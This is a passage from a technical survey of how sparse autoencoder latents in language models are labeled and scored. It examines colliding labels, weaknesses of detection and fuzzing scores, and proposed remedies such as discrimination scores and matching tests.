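| Partial overlap | Everything else | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are averages over SAEs, from a subset of the benchmark. Only about 30 percent of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fire on nearly the same tokens, so a similar direction is a poor guide to whether two latents are duplicates. Still, 30 percent is a lot, given that training rewards merging such duplicates.

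Only some of the 21.5 percent that fire separately are shards. Most pairs of unrelated latents also fire separately, so Zhang and Wang require further evidence that the two latents fire in related contexts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, compare example texts for the separate pairs in two passes. In both passes, it identified the latents as two varieties of one broader category for 15.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 3.3 percent of control pairs. It had too little evidence to judge about half of the pairs. When Zhang and Wang instead searched for pairs whose encoder directions also differ clearly, only 3 to 4 percent of redundant pairs qualified. Sharding therefore occurs but probably explains a small part of collisions.

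One of the pairs that GPT-5.6 Sol identified consists of a latent for "they" and a latent for "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, and they never fired together in a fresh set of texts. The label "third-person pronouns" fits both, and distinguishing them would require a label that mentions singular or plural.

Latents with similar decoder directions tend to have similar labels. The rank correlation of 0.42 reported above was computed on 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, and the relationship was positive in 130 of them. The explainer never saw the decoder directions, so the connection must come from the texts. Latents that add similar vectors tend to fire on related texts, and the explainer describes related texts in similar words.

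### Labeling each latent alone

Even latents that respond to clearly different things can receive the same label, because the standard prompt gives the explainer examples from only one latent at a time. If one latent's examples are all about cooking temperatures and another's are all about body temperatures, "temperatures" is a reasonable label for both. The explainer would need information about the second latent to determine that the first one's label should specify "cooking".

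Recent pipelines still work this way, with larger dictionaries and shorter labels. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 1,048,576 latents on three layers of a Qwen model and had GPT-5.5 label a large sample of latents from one of them. They prompted it for precise labels of two to six words, with examples such as "European capitals" instead of "locations" and "scientific terminology" instead of "science-related". But "scientific terminology" could still fit many latents in a dictionary of a million.

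Their explainer also receives the ten tokens that the latent promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. These lists come from the decoder direction and could distinguish the two latents for "the" in technical writing. The explainer can also return "Uninterpretable" if it finds no consistent pattern. This is better than inventing a pattern, but it puts all latents with that label in the same collision group.

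### Why few labels mean little information

A set of $k$ different labels can supply at most $\log_2 k$ bits about which latent is meant, however well the explainer words them. This is the limit applied earlier to McCann's 235 labels. The labels sort the latents into $k$ groups, and if the groups are equal in size, learning a latent's label divides the number of candidates by $k$.

The earlier formula for the information in a label shows why uneven groups supply less. Let $q_a = n_a/N$ be the share of latents that carry label $a$. The formula then becomes

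$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a q_a \log_2 n_a = -\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a \le \log_2 k$$

The last sum is the entropy of the labels, which measures how hard it is to guess the label of a randomly chosen latent. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when all $k$ labels are equally common. For example, if eight latents have four labels, with two latents per label, the labels supply $\log_2 4 = 2$ of the 3 bits needed to identify a latent. If one label covers five latents and the other three cover one each, they supply only 1.55 bits.

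Identifying one latent among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. If an explainer used 10,000 different labels equally often, each label would provide 13.3 bits and cover about 105 latents. In practice, some labels would be much more common than others, so the average latent would share its label with even more. Paraphrases reduce the useful information further, because this calculation counts them as different labels even when a reader cannot use them to tell latents apart.

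How many latents can have distinct labels depends on how many labels the explainer actually uses, not on how many short phrases are possible. A prompt that shows one latent at a time does nothing to stop the explainer from using stock phrases.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The choice of examples given to the explainer also affects which differences between latents its labels can capture. Paulo and colleagues compared labels from a latent's strongest examples with labels from its whole range of firing strengths, for more than 500 latents. Labels from the strongest examples were more specific and better at ruling out texts on which the latent does not fire, but they missed many texts on which it fires weakly. Labels from the whole range covered more of these texts and scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be useful.

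The two latents described earlier show how much this can matter. For the "buffer" latent, the narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the broad one scored 0.93. For the food latent, the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89. The label from the whole range of examples, the sentence about prepositions and articles, scored 0.54, barely above guessing.

Labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow can both cause collisions. A label about words near prepositions and articles would fit a large share of the latents in any dictionary. If the dictionary also had a latent that fires only on buffers and never on "buff" or "Buffy", the narrow label for the broader latent would describe this other latent better than the one it was written for.

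Zhuo and colleagues noticed that a latent's strongest examples often resemble one another, which led their explainer to describe a literal surface pattern and overlook the more general function. They therefore show the explainer five random examples along with the five strongest. A random sample can include the weaker firings that distinguish a latent from others, but it can also hide a clear pattern among weak and miscellaneous examples, as with the food latent.

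For some latents, no choice of examples seems to give a good label. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label one of these latents repeatedly from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same document, the labels were specific but wrong about most of the latent's firings, and they changed from document to document. One was about the band Greta Van Fleet, and another about childhood trauma. When the five came from different documents, the labels were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", and could belong to almost any latent.

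Sun and colleagues suggest that this latent marks which of a document's topics is currently active, rather than standing for any fixed topic. Its partner, a latent with a nearly opposite decoder direction, often becomes active in its place when the topic changes. To test this, they steered the model toward one latent or the other and had a judge decide which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge found only 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, but 71 percent when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latent might still represent an abstract property that is hard to describe. If their suggestion is right, "marks the current topic" would be an accurate label for both latents, so their labels would collide even with a perfect explainer.

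Dense latents make up a small part of a dictionary. Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B imply about 100 dense latents out of 16,000. But dense latents fire so often that a reader would see their labels on a large share of tokens.

### Which collisions are harmless?

A shared label can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the latents differ. To find the differences, a researcher can compare the tokens on which the latents fire, their decoder directions and their effects on the model's output.

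| Firing | Decoder directions | Likely relationship | What a shared label hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Similar | Duplicates | Little or nothing |
| One inside the other | Similar | General latent and special case | Which latent is narrower |
| Largely separate | Similar | Shards, or a latent and one that absorbed part of it | When each latent fires |
| Nearly the same | Different | Same trigger, different effects | What each latent does |
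| Largely separate | Different | Unrelated latents | When each fires and what it does |

Latents that are true duplicates should share a label. An explainer forced to give them different labels would have to invent a distinction, and a reader might believe it. Researchers still need the latents' index numbers to act on them, because switching off one duplicate may leave the other to produce the same effect.

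For shards, the harm of a shared label depends on what the reader uses it for. If the determiner latents shared a label, a reader could still learn from it roughly how both affect the model's predictions, but not which one fires on "whose". The most harmful collisions are between unrelated latents, such as the two "legal terminology" latents described earlier. Latents with the same trigger and different effects should be rare, since training tends to merge latents that fire together. Only 2 percent of Zhang and Wang's pairs with dissimilar decoder directions fired on nearly the same tokens.

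Two latents with similar decoder directions may still have different effects, because later layers might respond to the small difference between the directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that trimming redundant latents would require a procedure for determining whether later layers respond to such differences, which researchers would still have to devise. Adding each direction to the activations and observing the output, as Zhang and Wang did, tests for this more directly than comparing decoder directions.

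The choice of output measure also affects whether two latents appear to do the same thing. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained copies of a model. Both latents in one pair fired on the journal abbreviation "pone" in citations and promoted the period that comes next. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated, because their effects on all the other tokens were mostly noise. A researcher who looked only at the vocabulary-wide correlation would conclude that the latents do different things. It is safer to compare effects on the tokens that follow in real text.

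Latents in different layers can also share a label because they have the same effect on the output. McCann treats these as collisions between distinct latents. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* instead discusses latents in layers 4 and 5 that make the model more likely to produce a verb, and argues that researchers should identify them by this effect rather than by their layer. "Promotes verbs" is a good description of what such latents do in either layer, but a reader who wants to find one of them also needs to know its layer.

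If every pair of latents with similar decoder directions shared a label, about 30 percent of the collisions would involve latents that fire on nearly the same tokens, and most of these would probably be harmless. In the other 70 percent, the shared label would hide some difference in when the latents fire. Nobody seems to have made these comparisons for pairs chosen for having the same label, so the share of harmless collisions in a real dictionary is unknown.

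## Why can a colliding label still get a high score?

A collision can be harmful without lowering either label's score. Pipelines usually test a label on texts where the latent fires and on random texts where it does not. The random texts rarely have anything to do with the label, so a judge can reject nearly all of them even when the label is far too broad.

### A label that fits fifty times too many texts

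Suppose that out of 10,000 texts, a latent fires on 1 and its label fits 50, including that one. A perfect judge answers "yes" to exactly those 50. Balanced accuracy, a common form of the detection score, is the average of the judge's accuracy on firing texts and its accuracy on non-firing texts.

The judge accepts every firing text. Of the 9,999 non-firing texts, it wrongly accepts 49, or 0.49 percent. A test with equal numbers of firing texts and random non-firing texts therefore gives, on average,

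$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{9950}{9999}\right) \approx 99.8\%$$

But the latent fires on only one of the 50 texts that fit the label, so a reader who uses the label to predict firing is right 2 percent of the time. If the test draws its non-firing texts only from the other 49, the judge wrongly predicts firing on all of them, and balanced accuracy falls to $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 50\%$, the same as guessing.

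Small tests make the collision even harder to detect. In 2024, EleutherAI tested each label on 20 random non-firing texts. In this example, the chance that none of the 20 fits the label is $(9950/9999)^{20}$, or about 91 percent. If none does, the label gets a perfect score.

Testing on random texts does lower the scores of labels that fit a large share of ordinary writing. The label about prepositions and articles scored 0.54, presumably because it fits almost any text. But to lose ten points, the label in the example would have to fit about a fifth of all texts, 2,000 times as many as the latent fires on. "Legal terminology" fits far fewer texts than that, so both of the legal latents described earlier could score close to 100 percent. If the latent for Latin phrases fires on 1 text in 10,000, the chance that any of its texts appear among 20 random ones used to test the contract latent's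 label is 0.2 percent.

Real scores are well below this ceiling. EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* reports that its labels reached a balanced accuracy of 76 percent, and that accuracy could drop below 40 percent for less active latents. But such errors don't make the test more sensitive to breadth, because the 49 extra texts can lower the label's score by at most a quarter of a point, however often the judge is wrong about other texts.

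### McCann's proposition

McCann argues that the fault lies in the form of the score. Let $y_f$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which texts in a test set $T$ make latent $f$ fire. A detection score depends only on the label, this list and the texts:

$$S(f) = s(E(f),\, y_f,\, T)$$

McCann proves that two latents $f$ and $g$ get the same score if they have the same label and fire on the same test texts. By assumption, $E(f) = E(g)$ and $y_f = y_g$, so $s$ has the same inputs for both latents and gives the same output.

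The proposition is true but explains little about collisions, because its assumption is so strong, as McCann concedes. If two latents fire on the same texts, no label that describes what they fire on could separate them. McCann's remedy, the discrimination score, would not work for such a pair either, because it requires texts on which only one of the two fires. A label could separate them only by describing something else, such as the words each latent promotes. Equal scores alone also don't indicate a problem, since perfect labels for two unrelated latents would score the same.

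Detection scoring can penalize a colliding label if the non-firing texts include some that fit the label, so McCann goes too far in concluding that it is "by construction blind" to whether a label distinguishes its latent from the rest of the dictionary. The two legal latents share a label but fire on different texts. If half of the non-firing texts in the contract latent's test were court opinions with Latin phrases, the judge would accept them, and balanced accuracy would fall to about 75 percent with no change to the formula. The practical fault is therefore that pipelines use easy negatives.

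McCann also suggests that the proposition holds approximately for real collisions, because experts would not have given two latents the same label unless the latents tended to fire together. McCann did not measure how often such latents fire together, or run a judge on any of the labels. The annotators' notes give some reason for doubt. They describe one "plural nouns" latent that fires in algebra and another that fires in scientific writing and code, and these two may fire on few of the same texts.

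McCann's hypothetical, in which "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one of its latents, is also an odd example because most 32-token stretches of English probably contain a plural noun. If the latent fires only in algebra, the judge would wrongly accept most of the random texts in detection. The label would do better on fuzzing, where the judge considers only the marked words, because a few random words often include no plural noun. On detection, colliding labels are most likely to score well when they describe subjects that are rare in ordinary text but have several latents, such as law or base64.

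### Why broad labels lose less than narrow ones

A latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example EleutherAI credits to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates a further bias. The broad label "the word stop" has perfect recall because it fits every text on which the latent fires, but low precision because the latent fires on only some of the texts that fit. The narrow label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall because it misses the texts with "won't".

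Suppose that 1 random text in 500 contains "stop", and that 40 percent of the latent's firings follow "won't" (both numbers are invented). With random negatives, the broad label scores at least 99.9 percent. The narrow label scores 80 percent, because the judge misses 40 percent of the firing texts. To weight both faults equally in practice, a test would need many more texts with other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

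Simulation scoring has a similar bias. According to Zhang and Wang, Gao and colleagues objected that it depends too heavily on recall, so a broad label can score well even when it is inaccurate. EleutherAI explains that if a judge predicted that the latent fires on every "stop", its predictions would still correlate highly with the true activations, because most of the test text contains no "stop".

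McCann connects this bias to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. McCann argues that an explainer optimized for detection scores would learn to write generic labels that are true of a whole collision group. The proposition doesn't imply this, because it compares latents that already share a label and doesn't cover which label an explainer would choose.

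The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that the score favors generic labels only when the explainer is unsure exactly where a latent stops firing. In the example at the start of this section, the overly broad label loses 0.245 percentage points. A precise label loses half of whatever share of the firing texts it misses, so it scores lower than the broad one if it misses more than 1 firing text in 200. An unsure explainer therefore does better to guess broadly and avoid misses. If it can identify the boundary exactly, the exact label still gets the highest score.

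### Testing labels on similar texts

Random texts are a weak test of precision, so EleutherAI tried a harder one. For each latent, the researchers found the ten latents with the most similar decoder directions and used the texts that most strongly activated these neighbors as the non-firing examples. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80 percent to roughly chance, which means the judge accepted the neighbors' texts about as often as the latent's own. Accuracy rose again when they used less similar neighbors.

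This looks like strong evidence that the labels could not separate similar latents, but the test had a flaw. Similar latents often fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI did not remove texts on which the target latent fired too. For those texts, "yes" is the correct answer, but the test counts it as an error. If a share $c$ of the neighbors' texts also make the target fire, a perfect judge with a perfect label can score only

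$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + (1 - c)\bigr) = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With $c$ at 40 percent, the best possible score is 80 percent. Co-occurrence alone would bring a perfect label down to 50 percent only if the target fired on all of the neighbors' texts.

That much overlap seems unlikely. Zhang and Wang compared pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In about 45 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired on nearly the same tokens, or one fired mostly on tokens where the other also fired. But they studied other SAEs, and they measured overlap by token, which misses latents that fire on different tokens of the same text. The labels were probably too imprecise to separate many of the neighbors, but the size of the drop exaggerates how imprecise they were.

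A simple remedy, in principle, is to keep only the neighbors' texts on which the target latent does not fire, so that a "yes" to any of them is always an error.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use sentence similarity to find hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the ones a latent fires on but don't make it fire. For the "stop" latent, a sentence about a bus stop would be a hard negative. Ma et al. report that hard negatives are better for showing that a label is false, and that they expose biases in existing labeling methods. In their view, those methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and don't account for polysemanticity.

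Ma and colleagues also gave their labels a structured format made up of components, which could give the Socrates and Los Angeles latent one component for each meaning instead of a vague phrase that covers both. Their explainer revises its labels over several rounds, using a tree-based search. They found that the format and the explainer both improved label quality. However, a label with more components is not necessarily more distinctive, since two latents can share every component.

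Scores from tests with hard negatives are difficult to compare because they depend heavily on the mix of texts. For the example latent that fires on 1 text in 10,000, if a share $h$ of the non-firing texts comes from the 49 that fit the label and the rest are random, the score is about $1 - h/2$. The same label can therefore score anywhere from 50 to 99.8 percent. Even the best short label can also fail on a hard negative that contains exactly what the label describes but falls slightly short of the latent's firing threshold.

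### What FADE's purity adds

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores to separate the ways a label can fail. To calculate the one they call purity, they take natural texts with a range of activation levels and have a language model rate whether each expresses the concept in the label. They discard the texts that express it only partly and sort the rest by how strongly the latent fires. For each possible activation threshold $j$, they calculate the precision $p_j$, which is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and the recall $r_j$, which is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. Purity is the average precision:

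$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Precision and recall have the opposite roles here from those in EleutherAI's post. EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier that predicts firing, while Puri and colleagues treat the latent as a classifier that detects the concept. For them, high precision means that the label fits the texts on which the latent fires. Purity is therefore good at exposing labels that leave out part of what a latent does. One of their latents responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so a label about "each" gets low purity.

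Purity can also penalize a label for being too broad, but how much depends on the mix of texts. The overly broad label from the start of this section would get these scores if the model rated every text correctly:

| Random non-firing texts per firing text | Balanced accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| 9,999 (the natural ratio) | 99.8% | 2.5% |

As more ordinary, non-firing text is added to the test, balanced accuracy stays the same because it gives firing and non-firing texts equal weight, whatever their numbers. Purity falls because the concept texts on which the latent doesn't fire come to outnumber those on which it does. Purity can therefore show that a label is too broad if the test includes enough ordinary text, but with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, it does this no better than detection.

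Another FADE score, clarity, is often more revealing for labels that are nearly right. A language model writes new texts from the label, and clarity measures how much more strongly the latent fires on them than on random natural texts. One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label had high purity because the texts on which the latent fires most strongly contain the word "belt", but it was too imprecise for the language model to write texts that would make the latent fire.

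EleutherAI ran a simpler version of this test by asking a model to write ten texts for each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the latent fired on none of the ten texts. The label in the opening example would probably fail too, because if the latent fired on 2 percent of the texts written from it, the chance of ten misses would be 82 percent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labeled as instructions for web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the latent, but texts written from a label about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. This case was chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own explainer, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

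Clarity also falls more than purity as dictionaries grow. Puri and colleagues evaluated labels for 1,000 random latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. As dictionary size rose from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the average clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29 and their average purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Labels that Puri and colleagues generated scored higher but showed the same pattern, with clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. The researchers suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely and that the differences are hard for the explainer to describe. Labels that name the right general area but miss these differences are also the most likely to collide.

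FADE also provides a partial test of the Goodhart argument. In 2024, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an explainer on the labels with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues found that this explainer's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had slightly higher clarity than those from their own explainer, but much lower purity. Purity was also below average among neurons with simulation scores in the top tenth. These results fit the worry that optimizing one score harms other qualities. But labels with high clarity and low purity are specific and miss part of a neuron's behavior, which is close to the opposite of the generic labels that McCann predicts. The test is also inconclusive because the two explainers differed in other ways and neurons are more polysemantic than SAE latents.

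### High scores without reading the label

On some tests, even a rule that ignores the label can get a high score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents from GPT-2 Small. In texts where the latent fires, the pipeline marked only the tokens with at least 30 percent of the text's highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. In the other texts, it marked a fixed number of tokens for each run, averaging 3.6. This number was usually larger because it was based on how many tokens the latent fires on at any strength.

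A rule given this fixed number, which answers "no" whenever a text has that many marks, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that judged these runs. Chen also tried a rule that inferred the number from the marks in the run. On 500 latents set aside for this test, it scored 90.2 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for the judges. The result for a much smaller set of Gemma latents was inconclusive.

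Simulation tests have a related weakness. The tests by Bills and colleagues mix the texts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones, so a predictor can get a good score just by recognizing which texts are which. Chen calculated that giving every token the true average activation of its text would score 0.288 on average across 400 neurons. GPT-4, which read the labels and predicted each token separately, scored 0.160. A real predictor wouldn't know the true averages, but the comparison shows how much of the score depends on differences between texts.

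Chen found no sign that judges get their scores by counting marks, and removing that cue did not change the typical score of the one judge tested. Even so, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not, on its own, evidence that the label is good. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if the judge beats every rule that ignores the label, and no longer beats those rules when given a label from another latent.

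A colliding label could pass both checks. If a latent for contracts is labeled "legal terminology" and that label is replaced with one from a random latent, the new label might be about cooking, and the judge's accuracy would fall sharply. Swapping labels only between latents that have the same label would leave every score unchanged, because the judge would receive the same words.

### Similar texts and specific latents

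Replacing random texts with hard negatives makes the test stricter, but it may still not show whether a label separates its latent from another specific latent. For example, the latent that fires on "may" and "might" in medical abstracts has the label "words expressing uncertainty". A search for similar texts could return medical abstracts that contain no such words. A scorer using the label would correctly reject all of them, and the label would get a perfect score even though it cannot separate this latent from the one that fires on "maybe" and "I guess" in chat messages. The test would need to include those chat messages to detect the problem, but the search may not return them because they don't look much like medical abstracts.

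A label can also fail on hard negatives without colliding. Suppose a latent doesn't fire on sentences about bus stops, but its label is "the word stop". The label wrongly matches those sentences, so its score would fall. But if no other latent in the dictionary fires on "stop", a reader can still identify the right latent from the label.

McCann draws the same distinction between the method of Ma and colleagues, which uses similar texts on which the latent does not fire, and the discrimination score, which uses texts on which a specific other latent fires. EleutherAI's neighbor test also took its texts from specific latents, but it pooled the results across them. If a label separates its latent perfectly from nine neighbors and not at all from a tenth, and each neighbor contributes equally, the pooled balanced accuracy is 95 percent. A researcher would have to score each neighbor separately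 to find the one that the label also describes.

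## How can one test whether a label singles out its own latent?

A researcher can check whether a label singles out its latent by testing the label against each neighbor separately. McCann proposes a discrimination score for this test, which measures how often a judge, given only the label, prefers a text that activates the latent to one that activates a neighbor.

### The discrimination score

Let $J(t, E(f))$ be the probability that the judge gives to latent $f$ firing on text $t$, after reading the label $E(f)$. For a set $D(f)$ of $k$ neighbors, the score is

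$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \mathbb{E}_{(t^+,\,t^-)}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\}\Bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the judge prefers the right text and 0 otherwise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large set of texts through the model and record which latents fire on each text.
2. Choose the $k$ latents whose firing overlaps most with that of $f$. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
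3. For each neighbor $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $f$ fires on $t^+$ and $g$ does not, while $g$ fires on $t^-$ and $f$ does not.
4. Give the judge the label with each text, count the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average these shares over the neighbors.

A label that fits both latents equally well should win about half of its pairs, however high its detection score.

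Take the invented latent that fires on "may" and "might" in medical abstracts and has the label "words expressing uncertainty". Suppose that five of its eight neighbors fire on things like dosages and drug names, and the other three on "possibly", "suggests" and "appears to". With four pairs per neighbor, the label wins every pair against the first five and half of the pairs against the other three. The score is

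$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{8} \approx 0.81$$

The average score looks respectable even though the label does no better than chance for three of the neighbors. A report should therefore also give the score for the worst neighbor, which is 0.5 here.

Each pair takes two judgments, so the example needs $8 \times 4 \times 2 = 64$ judge calls. McCann estimates that these settings take roughly 32 times as many calls as a detection score, which would be right only if a detection score took two judgments. A detection test with 20 firing and 20 non-firing texts takes 40, so the discrimination score needs about 1.6 times as many calls. Judging several texts per call would reduce the number of calls for both.

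Four pairs are too few to trust the result for a single neighbor. If the judge would prefer the right text in 90 percent of all possible pairs against every neighbor, there is still a 35 percent chance that at least one of the eight neighbors scores 0.5 or less with four pairs each. Conversely, a label that cannot separate two latents at all wins all four pairs one time in 16. Twenty pairs per neighbor would make both errors very rare but would take 320 calls. One can use fewer calls by starting with four pairs and adding 16 more only for neighbors against which the label lost a pair. In the example, this adds 96 calls, for a total of 160, but it would still miss one colliding neighbor in 16.

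### Ties, missing pairs and overlooked neighbors

The formula counts a tie as a failure. A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" will often say "yes" to both texts when the label fits both. If all 12 pairs against the three hedging neighbors tie, the score in the example drops from 0.81 to 0.625, although the label is the same. A label that fits every neighbor's texts could score 0, which is worse than guessing. Giving half credit for ties fixes this without extra work. A judge that rates each text from 0 to 100 would produce fewer ties.

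A more serious problem is that some neighbors yield no valid pairs. Suppose one latent fires on all numbers and another only on percentages. Testing the label "percentages" requires a text on which the percentage latent fires and the number latent does not, but no such text exists. The researcher can instead let $t^+$ be any text on which the percentage latent fires. The judge then compares a text containing a percentage with one containing only other numbers, which tests the label fairly and takes no extra calls.

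This does not help with the label "numbers", because every text that fires the percentage latent also fires the number latent. A judge could separate the two latents if it were given both labels and chose the better one for each text. That takes one call per text, but the result depends on the quality of both labels.

For true duplicates, neither kind of pair exists. A program might skip such neighbors and take the next ones on the list, but this can raise the score by removing the hardest comparisons. In the example, dropping the three hedging neighbors would raise the score from 0.81 to 1. The number of skipped neighbors should therefore be reported with the score. The problem is common when neighbors are chosen by overlap, because the latents that overlap most have the fewest texts on which only one of them fires. On some of those texts, the other latent may have fallen just short of its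 firing threshold.

Choosing neighbors by overlap also leaves out many relevant latents. The latents for "the" and for possessives described earlier have similar decoder directions but rarely fire together, so neither would probably be among the other's eight neighbors. A second list, based on decoder directions, would include them. Making this list takes little compute because it needs no texts, but testing eight more neighbors adds 64 judge calls.

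Even two lists could miss the pair of "legal terminology" latents, which fire on different texts and may have unrelated decoder directions. Since the aim is to find colliding labels, a third list should contain the latents with the most similar labels, starting with any identical ones. Three lists of eight bring the total to 192 calls if they don't overlap.

The latents nearest to a given latent by decoder direction probably overlap little with those nearest by label. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) compares the two sets of neighbors for six latents. The neighbors by label had labels that nearly paraphrased the original, but they varied widely on the paper's measure of abstractness. The neighbors by decoder direction were about as abstract as the original latent but did not always share its topic. McCann expects that different ways of choosing neighbors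 would rank labels in a similar order, but has not tested this.

### Dividing the detection score by the group size

McCann also proposes a correction that needs no new judge calls. Collision-adjusted detection divides a label's detection score by the number of latents that carry the label:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f) = \frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{|C_E(f)|}$$

If every label in McCann's collection had a perfect detection score, the adjusted scores would average 33 percent, which is also the success rate calculated earlier for a reader who guesses within each group.

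The adjusted score is a poor way to score labels, though. A useless label gets a detection score of about 0.5 from guessing, and keeps it if the label is unique. A perfect label shared by two latents also gets 0.5, and one shared by three gets 0.33. An explainer would therefore score higher by writing unique nonsense than by giving three duplicates the same correct label. Rescaling the detection score so that guessing counts as zero would fix this, but true duplicates would still lose at least half their score even when their shared label is correct.

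Rewording a label avoids the penalty. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) mentions three latents that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labeled "ratings and scores", "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5" and "numerical rating '3'". A review that gives a film 3 out of 5 fits all three labels, but each is a different string, so none adds to the size of another's group.

The result also depends on how many latents the researcher pools. If one of the 101 "plural nouns" latents is the only one at its site, the researcher divides its detection score by 1 when scoring each site separately and by 101 when pooling all sites. As more of a dictionary is labeled, groups can grow but not shrink, so a latent's adjusted score can fall even though neither the latent nor its label has changed. Group size is more useful in a separate column beside the detection score, with a note on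 which latents were counted.

### Matching tests

In a matching test, the judge must pick the correct one of $k+1$ candidates, of which one comes from the target latent and $k$ come from other latents. The test measures top-1 accuracy, the share of trials in which the judge's first choice is correct. Random guessing gives an accuracy of $1/(k+1)$, which is 50 percent with one alternative, 33 percent with two and 11 percent with eight.

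The judge can read one text and choose among nine labels, or read one label and choose among nine sets of texts, each from a different latent. Choosing among labels takes less compute because the prompt is shorter. But the judge may then pick a label only because the others are poor, and several labels may be correct if more than one of the latents fires on the text. Choosing among sets of texts tests only the target's label, and it resembles how a reader searches a dictionary for a latent.

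A matching test penalizes collisions much more than an average over pairs does. In the example with eight neighbors, the label "words expressing uncertainty" lets the judge rule out five, but the judge then has to guess among the target and the three hedging latents. Its accuracy is therefore about 25 percent, compared with a discrimination score of 0.81. Even a label that wins 90 percent of its pairs against each of eight neighbors beats all eight only 43 percent of the time, if the comparisons are independent.

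Researchers have published matching tests, but these use random latents as the alternatives. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels describe what latents do to a model's output. They held one latent at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen latents, producing three sets of 12 texts. GPT-4o mini then read the first latent's label and had to pick the matching set.

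For SAEs on the main activation stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels written from example texts led to the right set 49 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Labels written from the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes reached 56.5 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, so they used thousands of latents. *SAEExplainer* reports the same kind of test for two layers in each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 33 and 69 percent, and labels from the paper's own explainer scored 4 to 15 points higher in all six cases.

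These results show that many labels contain some information about a latent's effect, but they are almost no help in detecting collisions. If 20 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 share a label, the chance that either of two random alternatives has that label is about 1 in 400. Choosing the alternatives from the target's neighbors would fix this with no extra calls.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over one turn of a conversation, then tested whether a judge could match a turn's list of labels to its text, with nine random alternatives. The best accuracy over 2,000 turns was 95 percent. However, a long list can identify a turn even when its individual labels collide. On a reply about car safety, two latents from one dictionary fired, labeled "Regulatory compliance, safety standards,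 and industry guidelines content" and "Explaining technical industry standards and regulatory frameworks". Both labels help to identify the reply, but a reader would struggle to say how the two latents differ.

A low score in a matching test can mean that the label is bad or that the latents are too alike for any label to separate them. A test without labels can help distinguish the two cases. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people and language models five texts at a time. Four activated the same latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activated only other latents. People found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 latents, against 20 percent for guessing, and their results agreed closely with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a rank correlation of 0.85).

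Paulo and Belrose's test would also work with intruders drawn specifically from similar latents, though they did not choose intruders this way. If a judge can spot a similar latent's text among the target's texts but fails when it has only the label, the label omits a difference that is visible in the texts. If the judge fails both times, a better label may not exist.

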